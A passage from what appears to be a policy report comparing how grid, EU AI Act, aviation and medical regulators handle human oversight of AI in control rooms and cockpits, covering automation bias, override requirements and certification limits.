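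| Review automatic schemes before use (PRC-012-2) | Yes if engineers fix the triggers in advance; otherwise unclear |
| Authorise software changes (CIP-010-4) | Yes for a fixed model; unclear for one that learns in service |
| Use certified people in operating positions (PER-003-2) | Unclear if software performs the position's tasks |
| Obey and repeat instructions (TOP-001-6, COM-002-4) | Unclear if software gives the instruction |
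| Limit how often AI may be wrong, or test whether operators catch its errors | No such rule |

The rule requiring certified people is the biggest obstacle to an empty control room. A company that let software do the work would still have to supervise it and respond when it failed, so the company would have a weak argument that it had no operating position left to staff. But PER-003-2 doesn't specify how many people a control room needs, so a company could keep one certified person and give that person far more to watch.

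NERC defines an operating instruction as a command from "operating personnel", so if an AI system told a power station to reduce its output, the station's owner could reasonably ask whether it had to obey. The company using the AI could avoid this problem by having a system operator issue the command, but the AI's role would then be only advisory.

The process for remedial action schemes looks like the best route to approval, but NERC defines such a scheme as one that detects "predetermined" conditions. An AI system that chose between two reviewed actions when line A failed would probably fit that definition. A reinforcement-learning agent that could rearrange three large substations would not fit easily, because it could choose among millions of arrangements and would learn in training which conditions trigger each one. Reviewers might accept a runtime guard that blocked any arrangement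 not on a list they had approved, though the agent would then lose some of its advantage over people.

People in the industry also disagree about access. CIP-004 requires background checks and training before a person gets electronic access to important grid systems. A February 2026 opinion post on Energy Central, a website for the power industry, rejects a suggestion to rewrite this standard so that AI agents could qualify as if they were cleared employees. It argues that nobody can definitively audit a large language model, and that a problem that seems fixed may come back in a slightly different form. This is a strong argument against giving a general language-model agent control of breakers, but a weaker one against using a small controller with a few inputs, which engineers can test much more thoroughly.

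The standards mostly cover the high-voltage grid and larger power stations. An AI controller for thousands of small batteries could therefore affect the grid without having to meet many of these requirements.

### What NERC, FERC and the regional bodies have said about AI

In April 2024, a few months before its white paper on AI in control rooms, NERC was mostly optimistic about AI. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which it submitted to the Department of Energy, says that AI could adjust protection settings automatically and let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. Using less experienced operators this way would help with a shortage of skilled workers, but judging by the mammography experiment, they are also the least able to tell when AI is wrong.

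NERC does not appear to have written a standard for AI in control rooms since then. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory paper, found "no widespread regulation" of AI in the electricity industry and expected rules to lag behind its use. They suggest matching safeguards to consequences. An AI system that writes energy reports for customers can run with little supervision, while one that operates protective equipment may need a conventional fallback and a manual mode. They also warn that small utilities, which face lighter regulation, often lack the bargaining power to get suppliers to change a product.

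FERC and NERC have been much more active on the electricity that AI consumes. In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for data centres and other computing loads, according to Patel's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026). The draft standards would apply to loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more, according to Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026). These rules would treat an AI data centre as a large customer and would not cover AI that helps to run the grid.

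Texas RE, the regional body that enforces NERC's standards in most of Texas, gave more direct advice in a March 2026 presentation. It rated AI a moderate risk and called it "a tool and not a replacement for engineers or operators". It advised human review of AI recommendations and told companies to fit AI into the existing standards.

The presentation also included a small example that shows the limits of human review. A model predicted which of 45 points on a local grid were at risk of voltage problems. It classified 38 points (84%) correctly but missed five of the 21 that were at risk. A person who reviewed only the 18 points it flagged could have caught its two false alarms but none of its five misses. The example used a single snapshot of a grid with no equipment failures, so the error rates don't apply to a real control room. But the same problem would arise with any tool used to direct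 operators' attention.

### The CISA guidance

The most detailed official advice so far on AI in control systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it in December 2025 with other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. It covers computers that monitor or control physical equipment in power grids and other infrastructure. Following it is voluntary.

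The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They are stricter about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". An assistant like eGridGPT could still fit this advice, since a system operator makes the decision. But the agencies note that companies typically use language models in business systems, and eGridGPT would bring one into the control room.

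Much of the advice addresses matters on which NERC's standards are silent:

- Companies should set thresholds at which equipment goes back to conventional automation or manual control.
- Operators should keep their manual skills and learn to check AI output against other sensors, or even their own senses.
- Logs should record AI actions under a separate identity, so that investigators can tell them from those of people and ordinary software.
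- Contracts should let the operator switch AI features off and require suppliers to disclose signs that a product can give bad advice.
- Data should flow out to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the control network.

In the switching example, the logs would show whether the AI system or a person had opened the breaker, and the thresholds would determine when the AI system was no longer allowed to open breakers. But the guidance doesn't specify an acceptable error rate or a method for testing whether operators notice mistakes. It recommends that operators ask for explanations of AI output, but acknowledges that nobody knows whether the available explanation tools are good enough for control systems.

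Keeping a human in the loop does not help in an event as fast as the 2025 grid collapse in Spain and Portugal. For AI that changes how equipment is controlled, the agencies also suggest safety thresholds and alternative sensors, which can trigger human intervention. In a fast event, the thresholds would have to block the AI's command automatically and notify the operator afterwards.

### Australia and Britain

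The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the main grid in the east and south of Australia. After a failure, the National Electricity Rules require AEMO to take all reasonable actions to return the grid to a secure state within 30 minutes. A grid is secure if it can withstand the next credible failure.

In North America, the general 30-minute rule sets how often companies must check for problems. Only the most serious limits have a 30-minute maximum for getting back within them. If line A had just failed, leaving the grid exposed to another failure, Australia's AEMO would have 30 minutes to fix that, whether a person or an AI system proposed the switching. A deadline like this makes it easier to use results to judge AI that takes actions itself. It also pressures an operator to accept a plausible recommendation without a full study when the 30 minutes are nearly over.

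Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance on AI in May 2025. It recommends that energy companies match their safeguards to the risk and make someone accountable for each use of AI. The guidance adds no new legal duties, and companies remain responsible under their existing licences for what their AI systems do. Britain has no equivalent of the NERC certificate, so the company that runs its national control room trains and authorises its own engineers. If it wanted AI to take over some of their work, it would still have to show that the grid was secure, but the American question of whether software can fill a certified position would not arise.

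## What does the EU AI Act require of those who oversee critical infrastructure?

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to understand, override and stop any AI system it classifies as high-risk. For electricity supply, this requirement will apply from 2 December 2027. AI that switches power lines by itself would probably count as high-risk. Most tools that only forecast or advise probably would not, so the Act does little about operators who come to rely on bad advice.

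### When AI in electricity supply counts as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists uses that make an AI system high-risk. Point 2 covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Nearly everything depends on the term "safety component", which lawmakers redefined in July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component qualifies if either of these is true:

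- its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property
- its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property

The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, determines the system's intended purpose. According to the regulation's preamble, a system has no safety function if it only assists users, optimises performance, improves efficiency, automates a task or adds convenience.

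The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May, before the new definition, and are narrower. Under them, the AI has to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity directly, for example by triggering a safe stop in dangerous conditions. AI used solely for cyber-security doesn't qualify, and a backup that could prevent the damage makes the AI less likely to be classified as a safety component. The Commission also reads point 2 as covering only companies that a member state has formally identified as critical, so the same software could be high-risk at a national grid company but not at a small local one.

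Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the Annex III list from the high-risk rules. The exemption covers AI that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for departures from past decisions, or prepares material for a later assessment. A provider that claims the exemption has to document its reasoning and register the system. Requiring a person to approve the output isn't enough to qualify.

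This guidance is still a draft, and the European Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

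### Three grid tools against the definition

| Tool | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Load forecast | No | Separate equipment handles safety |
| Operator's assistant | Probably not | It only informs a person's decision |
| Automatic switching agent | Probably, if a critical entity uses it | A wrong action could endanger people directly |

The load forecast is the easiest case to classify because the European Commission lists demand forecasting among its examples of AI that is not high-risk. The Commission also counts forecasts of grid imbalances as not high-risk, even though they could mislead companies and affect the grid's stability, because it considers them to have no direct link to harm.

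The operator's assistant is harder to classify. The Commission excludes an assistant that predicts consumption and makes recommendations from the high-risk category, but an assistant like eGridGPT would recommend how to relieve an overload. The Commission's closest examples contradict each other. AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk, but AI that detects anomalies for an operator to check is not. The Commission also states that human involvement does not affect whether a use falls under Annex III, which is hard to reconcile with the second example.

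The Commission also excludes AI that warns the control room of an impending outage, partly because a false warning does not cause an outage. This reasoning overlooks missed warnings, which can be worse, as FirstEnergy's missing alarms showed in 2003.

The Commission gives no example of a switching agent, but one that opens breakers to keep a line from overheating seems to fit the May draft, which includes AI that adjusts how infrastructure functions to limit physical damage. Its provider could argue that the draft doesn't cover the agent, because protective relays already protect the line and the agent only makes better use of the grid. But relays protect equipment, and a blackout harms people mainly by cutting off their electricity. The July definition fits this case better, because an agent that disconnected the wrong lines could endanger people whatever its provider intended.

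### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Paragraph 4, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The last column shows how each clause applies to a switching agent.

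| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that its training included no cases with two lines out for maintenance |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that months of good switching say little about a rare fault |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Know whether "95%" is the chance that an action is safe or just a ranking score |
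| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Switch by hand during a storm, or restore the previous arrangement |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Halt it without leaving a substation half switched |

Meeting clause (e) takes more engineering than adding a stop button. Suppose the agent moves a city's lines between busbars in four steps. If the operator stops it after the second, the city might depend on a single line. The provider would have to work out, for each step, whether the agent should freeze, finish or go back.

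Clause (b) requires only that the overseer be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness doesn't reliably prevent the bias, and the pilots in Stein's review showed it despite their good intentions.

### The provider's duties and the deployer's

The provider has to build the oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out. The provider also writes the instructions for use. A grid company that develops its own switching agent is both provider and deployer.

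The deployer's main duties, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, are to follow the system's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Where the deployer controls the input data, it must also ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* sets out. For a grid company, this could mean checking that the agent receives correct breaker positions.

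If the instructions give an operator 30 seconds to review each action, but the company has the same operator watch three other agents and answer the telephone, the company has probably failed to provide the necessary support. If the instructions allow only two seconds, the provider has probably failed to design a system that people can oversee.

Article 26 does not set a crew size or require an examination. In July, the European Union weakened a separate duty to support employees' "AI literacy" by specifying that companies need not guarantee any particular level of it.

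### Dates and the missing standard

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

Systems already in use get a grace period. If one unit of a switching agent is lawfully in service before December 2027, the provider can keep supplying the same model without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. Retraining could change how the agent responds to a fault without changing its software structure, so regulators will have to decide when retraining counts as a design change.

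Article 14 doesn't specify reaction times or error rates. A harmonised standard could supply some of this detail, and the system of a provider that followed it would be legally presumed to comply. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in 2023, but the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated that month.

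The human oversight standard is still a draft. In December 2025, interim advice from Spain's AI agency, AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), referred to a draft that combined oversight with logging and transparency. Oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. The German standards body's edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists in its contents reaction times, cases where it is technically impossible for people to intervene in real time, and tests for automation bias. A requirement to test for automation bias would go well beyond making people aware of it.

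The public could comment on the draft until 7 October, according to DIN. Under a temporary measure that CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted to speed up the work, a draft that gets a positive result at this stage can skip the usual formal vote. The standards bodies would then address the comments in the next version, so the first version could contain problems reviewers had already pointed out.

### What would make the oversight effective?

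A standard still needs some idea of what effective oversight is. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is difficult to define when oversight is effective or when someone understands an AI system's limits well enough. Sterz and colleagues, as summarised by Faas and colleagues, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they have the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and fitting intentions.

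Imagine an operator supervising a switching agent on a night shift.

The agent carries out four switching steps ten seconds apart, but the operator needs a minute to understand what it is doing. The stop button works, but the agent finishes before the operator has a reason to press it. The operator would have real power to change the outcome if the agent announced its plan and waited two minutes before acting. That delay would be acceptable for a possible overload but not for a runaway rise in voltage like Spain's in 2025.

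**Access to the relevant facts.** The operator needs to see which lines are in service, what the agent plans to do and what would happen if another line failed. At least some of this information must come from instruments that the agent doesn't use. Otherwise, a false reading of a breaker's position could make a dangerous plan look safe to both the operator and the agent.

Sterz and colleagues say overseers need **self-control**, meaning they must be in charge of their own actions, which they may not be if they are exhausted or drunk. At four in the morning, after hours with nothing to do, an operator may look at the screen without taking it in. Shorter watches, rest breaks and a second operator would help more than another warning on the screen.

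The operator must have fitting intentions, meaning they want to catch the agent's errors. A company can undermine this by demanding a written justification for every override but none for accepting the agent's plan, or by praising operators who keep costs down. Operators may then reasonably conclude that the company wants them to approve the agent's plans.

Because all four conditions are necessary, small weaknesses add up. If each held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only

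$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81$$

or 81% of the time. In practice they would often fail together, since a tired operator also takes in fewer facts. That would raise the overall figure, but it would also concentrate the lapses in the worst hours of the night.

Article 14 mostly covers the overseer's power and access to facts, because a provider can build those into a product. The overseer's self-control and intentions depend on the deployer's shifts, staffing and incentives. Article 26 addresses these qualities only in general terms such as "authority" and "support", so a company could buy a fully compliant AI agent and still have ineffective oversight.

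### Can people do what the law assumes?

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies government algorithms, argued in 2022 that people often can't do what oversight laws expect of them. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, quote his conclusion that people "are unable to perform the desired oversight functions". Green also argued that such laws can make matters worse, because a faulty algorithm becomes easier to defend once a person nominally checks it, and nobody has to fix it. He would instead rely mainly on institutions. Before an agency could use an algorithm, it would have to justify using it and show evidence that its staff can oversee it.

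The experiments on automation bias support much of the first point. The second is plausible for control rooms, where a company might install a mediocre assistant because an operator makes the final decision, and the operator could then be blamed. Kandikatla and Radeljić mention a similar worry in medicine, that clinicians may become scapegoats for failures of AI they could not understand.

Kandikatla and Radeljić prefer to match human involvement to risk, with people approving or guiding the output of riskier AI and only monitoring AI that poses little risk. This doesn't really answer Green, because it relies most on people where mistakes matter most, without showing that people can catch those mistakes. They also acknowledge that human review can cause harmful delays in emergencies, and on a grid, some of the most dangerous events are also the fastest.

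A better reply is that Green's evidence concerns government algorithms, which often make predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Officials can rarely check such predictions at the time. Grid operators can compare an AI system's output with meter readings and a power-flow study, and they can practise handling known faults on simulators. The Halden crew that checked every step of a computerised procedure shows that training and working rules can improve oversight. Nuclear regulators already do much of what Green wants, since a plant can count on an operator's action in its safety case only after showing that crews can perform it reliably.

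This reply applies only to tested oversight, and Article 14 does not clearly require testing. The Act would answer much of Green's objection if the final standard made providers measure how often operators catch wrong outputs. If the standard required only training material and a warning about automation bias, his objection would largely hold for the Act.

### Aviation, medical devices and nuclear plants

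The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to aviation, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules. From August 2028, they will apply to medical devices that need outside assessment, alongside medical device law, although the Commission can limit requirements that duplicate that law.

How point 2 applies to nuclear plants is less clear. The European Commission excludes AI safety components used in nuclear energy production from point 2, because the directive that defines critical infrastructure leaves specifically nuclear matters to other treaties and laws. AI in a reactor's protection system would therefore be left to nuclear regulators. The Commission also says that point 2 "could" cover safety components in a nuclear plant's electrical equipment, but does not define where that equipment begins.

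An AI system that protects the transformer connecting the plant to the grid is probably on the electrical side. One that controls the turbine is harder to classify. The turbine drives the generator, but it runs on steam that carries heat away from the reactor, and a turbine trip can shut the reactor down. A plant could end up with two AI systems that affect the same reactor, only one of which has to comply with Article 14.

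## How do aviation regulators divide authority between people and AI?

Aviation regulators give the pilot the final say over a flight. Europe's EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they take from a person, while the American FAA treats AI as another kind of equipment that its designer is responsible for. Both are starting with uses where a mistake would do little harm, and EASA won't yet accept machine learning whose failure could cause a crash.

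### Final authority and the power to override

An FAA rule makes the pilot in command the "final authority" on the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency, the pilot may deviate from any flight rule as far as the emergency requires.

In one situation, a machine's advice outranks a person's instruction: pilots now have to follow their collision-avoidance system over a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. In 2002, a crew over Überlingen, Germany, followed a controller's instruction to descend while their system was signaling a climb. The other crew followed their own system's instruction to descend, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, the newest version of the system uses risk models developed with machine learning.

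Europe and the United States have similar design rules for large airliners, and these rules support the pilot's authority. Under section 25.1329, each pilot must have a control within reach that quickly disconnects the autopilot, and pushing against the autopilot must not create a hazard. Section 25.1302 requires displays and controls that give the crew what they need for their tasks. It also requires equipment to behave predictably and let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task.

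A pilot's final legal authority doesn't always include complete physical control of the aircraft. On Airbus fly-by-wire jets, the flight computers normally limit how steeply the aircraft can bank or pitch, however far the pilot moves the stick.

### Where the one-in-a-billion target comes from

Section 25.1309 requires failures that could do more harm to be less likely. The regulators' guidance gives approximate probability limits, and engineers develop software more rigorously when its failure could do more harm.

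| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to work reliably | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or much less safety margin | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |

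The strictest limit comes from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk among them:

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

A single fault, however unlikely, must also never cause a catastrophic failure. These protections depend on engineers correctly judging how severe a failure would be, which Boeing did not do for the 737 MAX.

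### EASA's levels, from advice to autonomy

In a 2024 concept paper, EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The agency starts from the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues described, then asks how far a person can supervise the decisions and actions.

| Level | Example | Who decides | How a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | AI predicts how fast an aircraft will climb | The person | Disregard the prediction |
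| 1B: assistance | AI suggests a radio frequency | The person | Reject or change the suggestion |
| 2A: cooperation | AI carries out an automatic landing | The person, or the AI under the person's direction | Check every decision and stop any action |
| 2B: collaboration | A virtual co-pilot shares the work with a pilot | Each makes some decisions | Stop any action |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | AI flies a fleet of drones that one operator supervises | The AI | Override it after an alert, if safety requires |
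| 3B: unsupervised automation | AI operates with nobody involved | The AI | Nobody can |

A system's level reflects the most authority it can ever have, and developers must choose the higher level when in doubt. A company therefore can't classify a product as an adviser if it can do more than advise, even if it usually only advises. The boundary between advice and action is less clear than the table suggests, because EASA writes that people implement all actions at Level 1, but a later note in the same paper allows some automatic action there. For instance, the system might tune the radio itself after a pilot accepts a suggested frequency.

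The step from 2B to 3A matters most for oversight because the person stops following the work and waits for an alert. If the AI goes wrong without triggering one, the operator is in much the same position as FirstEnergy's staff in 2003.

EASA also limits the use of AI according to how severe its failures could be. For now it will not accept supervised machine learning, which learns from labelled examples, in components that need software level A or B. It accepts unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled examples, only at level D. A virtual co-pilot whose wrong decision could crash the aircraft would therefore be unacceptable today, even if the pilot could override it.

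### The 2025 proposal

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA says the proposal responds to the part of the EU AI Act that contains Article 14. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and sets general requirements for developing AI, designing it around its users and considering its ethical effects. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that AI would not be allowed to keep learning in service. Developers would retrain it separately and introduce each update through a controlled process.

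Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not published its responses in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas such as air traffic control. EASA planned it for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

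EASA has started work on AI with more authority. In June 2026, it released a draft of its next concept paper, which covers Level 3 and reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). The draft was open for comment until 12 August.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers. It warned against rules that could give AI even limited authority where safety is at stake. The association has identified a real difficulty, though pilots also have an interest in keeping their jobs. At Level 2B, EASA gives the pilot only partial authority but still holds the pilot accountable for the operation, so a pilot could have to answer for a decision the virtual co-pilot made.

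The association's position would be hard to apply consistently, since crews already let conventional equipment land the aircraft. A more workable rule would hold pilots responsible only for decisions they had the time and information to correct. EASA (2026) seems to recognise the problem in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities. The agency writes that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the person's role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

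### The FAA treats AI as equipment

The FAA states in its roadmap that "AI cannot be a copilot". This conflicts with EASA's example for Level 2B, a virtual co-pilot that discusses plans with the pilot in ordinary language. The FAA worries that such descriptions make people think AI can be responsible for something, or that it will fail as a person would. Pilots need to know that they cannot reason or negotiate with the system as they would with a colleague. The FAA considers responsibility to move towards the system's designer when automation takes over a person's task.

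The FAA distinguishes between learned AI, which stays fixed in service, and learning AI, which continues to change. Developers can test each version of a learned system before use, but for a learning system they would have to show that the learning process is safe. The FAA gives this work lower priority and expected in 2024 that it would remain in early research for more than three years.

AI built by machine learning doesn't fit the usual method for approving aircraft software. Engineers normally trace each part of a program to a requirement, and each requirement to what the aircraft must do. Training sets the thousands of numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour, and no engineer can link each number to a requirement.

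Another standard check measures how much of a program the tests have run. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that a single test can run every part of a neural network, so a perfect score would show almost nothing about how the network behaves in other conditions.

The FAA is learning from individual projects before writing general rules. It has approved an issue paper, which sets out how Collins Aerospace can show that a neural network for recommending cruising altitudes meets the rules. The network replaces a slower conventional calculation. The pilot decides whether to follow its advice, and the software needs only level D assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, explain that the company deliberately chose a low-risk function. The project tests what evidence the FAA will accept, but the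 same evidence might not be enough for a system that flies the aircraft.

The FAA planned to publish position papers in early 2026 on particular uses of AI. It thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible within three to five years of the roadmap, between 2027 and 2029.

It also calls for research on runtime guards and raises the question of why a backup that can guarantee safe performance should not be the main system. One answer is that the backup may be safe but inefficient. For example, a simple controller might keep an aircraft well clear of storms by taking long detours. An AI controller could find shorter routes, with the simple controller taking over only when the aircraft nears a safety limit.

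### Why EASA did not approve a single pilot in cruise

Large airliners need at least two pilots. Manufacturers have explored letting one rest during the cruise while the other flies alone, and perhaps later using only one pilot for the whole flight. A study for EASA, led by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, examined both ideas through surveys, workshops and simulator experiments.

With today's cockpits, EASA concluded, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that a single pilot in cruise would be as safe as two. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reported the conclusion that June. EASA identified five problems:

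- The aircraft would need a reliable way to detect that the pilot had become incapacitated.
- A pilot alone in a quiet cockpit may become tired or drowsy.
- A resting pilot may be groggy after waking, a condition known as sleep inertia.
- Nobody else is there to cross-check the pilot's actions.
- The pilot may need to use the toilet.

A calculation that aviation doctors call the 1% rule gives an idea of how much a second pilot contributes. A pilot with a 1% chance of sudden incapacitation in a year has about a one-in-a-million chance in any hour. Suppose that a tenth of a short flight is critical, and that the second pilot fails to take over once in 100 times. The chance of a crash per hour is then

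$$10^{-6} \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 10^{-9}$$

With one pilot asleep during the cruise, there is more time to recover but nobody in the cockpit to notice. To keep the risk at one in a billion, the chance $q$ that the monitoring equipment and the woken pilot together fail to save the aircraft has to satisfy

$$10^{-6} \times q \le 10^{-9}$$

They could fail no more than once in 1,000 incapacitations. This limit covers only one of the five problems, and such a low rate would be hard to confirm in experiments with a limited number of pilots.

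EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove the second pilot, though it did not find that single-pilot flying was necessarily unsafe. Its next step is a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the crew's alertness, but manufacturers will first have to prove its benefits with two pilots on board.

### Who oversees AI in air traffic control?

Air traffic control spreads oversight across more people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which AI predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warns of possible collisions and recommends new routes.

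| Role | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Aircraft in one sector, and the AI's predictions and advice | Accept, change or reject the advice |
| Supervisor | Workload and the performance of tools across sectors | Split or merge sectors, or switch off a faulty tool |
| Engineers and developers | Logs and patterns of errors | Replay incidents, and redesign or retrain the AI |
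| Compliance staff | Audits and incident reports | Demand evidence or suspend a system |

Suppose the AI recommends that an aircraft climb to avoid another, but the climb would put it in the path of a third. The controller sees this on the radar and gives a different instruction. The supervisor asks whether controllers in other sectors have had similar trouble. Engineers then use the logs to check the wind estimates and route calculations behind the advice. In most organisations, a corrected version often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use it.

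The controller still has to catch the first error in time. If the AI predicts a conflict 20 minutes ahead, the controller has time to compare several routes. If the AI misses it and another alarm sounds when the aircraft are 30 nautical miles apart, they could be two minutes from collision, because two airliners flying towards each other at 450 knots each get 15 nautical miles closer every minute.

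Gaube and colleagues also identify risks in the arrangement itself. Controllers may be too busy to check the AI's advice, and it may be unclear whether a problem is the controller's responsibility or the supervisor's. They wrote the case to test a template for describing oversight, so it shows how an organisation could divide the duties but not how often controllers catch errors.

The FAA regulates aviation and runs air traffic control in the United States. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the FAA used machine learning offline to search incident reports for similar risks elsewhere.

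### What carries over to a reactor or grid control room

EASA's levels would transfer fairly easily to nuclear plants and power grids. A grid assistant like eGridGPT would be at Level 1B, and an agent that switches lines while an operator follows and can stop any step would be at Level 2. One operator watching a fleet of self-running microreactors would be much closer to Level 3A. Nuclear and grid regulators could also copy the plan for the smart cockpit by requiring companies to prove an AI system's benefits with a full crew before using the system to justify a smaller crew.

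Aviation's crew numbers don't apply to nuclear plants. Removing one of two pilots leaves nobody in the cockpit to check the remaining pilot. An American site with one running reactor has at least four licensed people on shift, so removing one would still leave others to notice a mistake. A single pilot is more comparable to a small grid control room at night.

A reactor can shut down within seconds, although it still needs cooling, while an airliner over an ocean may be hours from a runway. Many air traffic organisations keep a basic backup system that does just enough to get every aircraft down safely. A grid has no comparable safe state, since switching it off causes the blackout that its operators are trying to prevent. If AI that acts on a grid fails, something else has to keep controlling the grid.

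The time people have to act varies within each industry. A pilot may have minutes to deal with a fault in cruise but only seconds near the ground. A reactor crew may have half an hour to restore cooling water, but the voltage collapse in Spain and Portugal left no one time to decide.

Aviation also accumulates experience much faster. Airliners around the world fly tens of millions of hours a year, often in identical aircraft, so a fault in one can alert the operators of the others. The 94 American reactors together could run for at most about 820,000 hours a year, and would need more than 1,200 years to reach a billion hours. Reactors differ in design, and every grid has its own layout, so good results at one site are weaker evidence for the next.

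## How do medical regulators treat machines that act before a person agrees?

The FDA lets some machines treat patients without anyone approving each action first, provided their makers show beforehand that the limits, alarms and fallbacks work. Software that only advises a clinician can be exempt from FDA regulation, but only if the clinician can check the advice. Automated insulin pumps are a useful test of these rules because many people wear them and the FDA publishes their trial results and recalls.

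### Advice that a clinician can check

In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some clinical software from the legal definition of a medical device. The software must meet four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
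3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the data the software uses, describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and flag missing or unexpected data about the patient. In one FDA example, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The doctor has plenty of time, but can't see which parts of the record the software used or what most influenced its suggestions. The software therefore fails the criterion and counts as a device.

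The FDA also regulates software for urgent decisions as a medical device, because the professional using it is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The agency warns that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. It doesn't plan to enforce device rules against software that uses records and a blood test to estimate a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but it does regulate the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

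The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Under the earlier version, time-critical uses failed both the third and fourth criteria. According to the National Law Review, the FDA removed the reference to time-critical use from the third criterion, but such uses still fail the fourth. The revision matters more for software that gives a single recommendation. Such software is still formally a device, but the FDA won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

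Critics had argued that the FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software added conditions that weren't in the law (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). The FDA defended that guidance in January 2025, then loosened it a year later without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call unusual in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. Independent review is now more important because a clinician who sees only one answer has no alternatives on the screen to compare it with.

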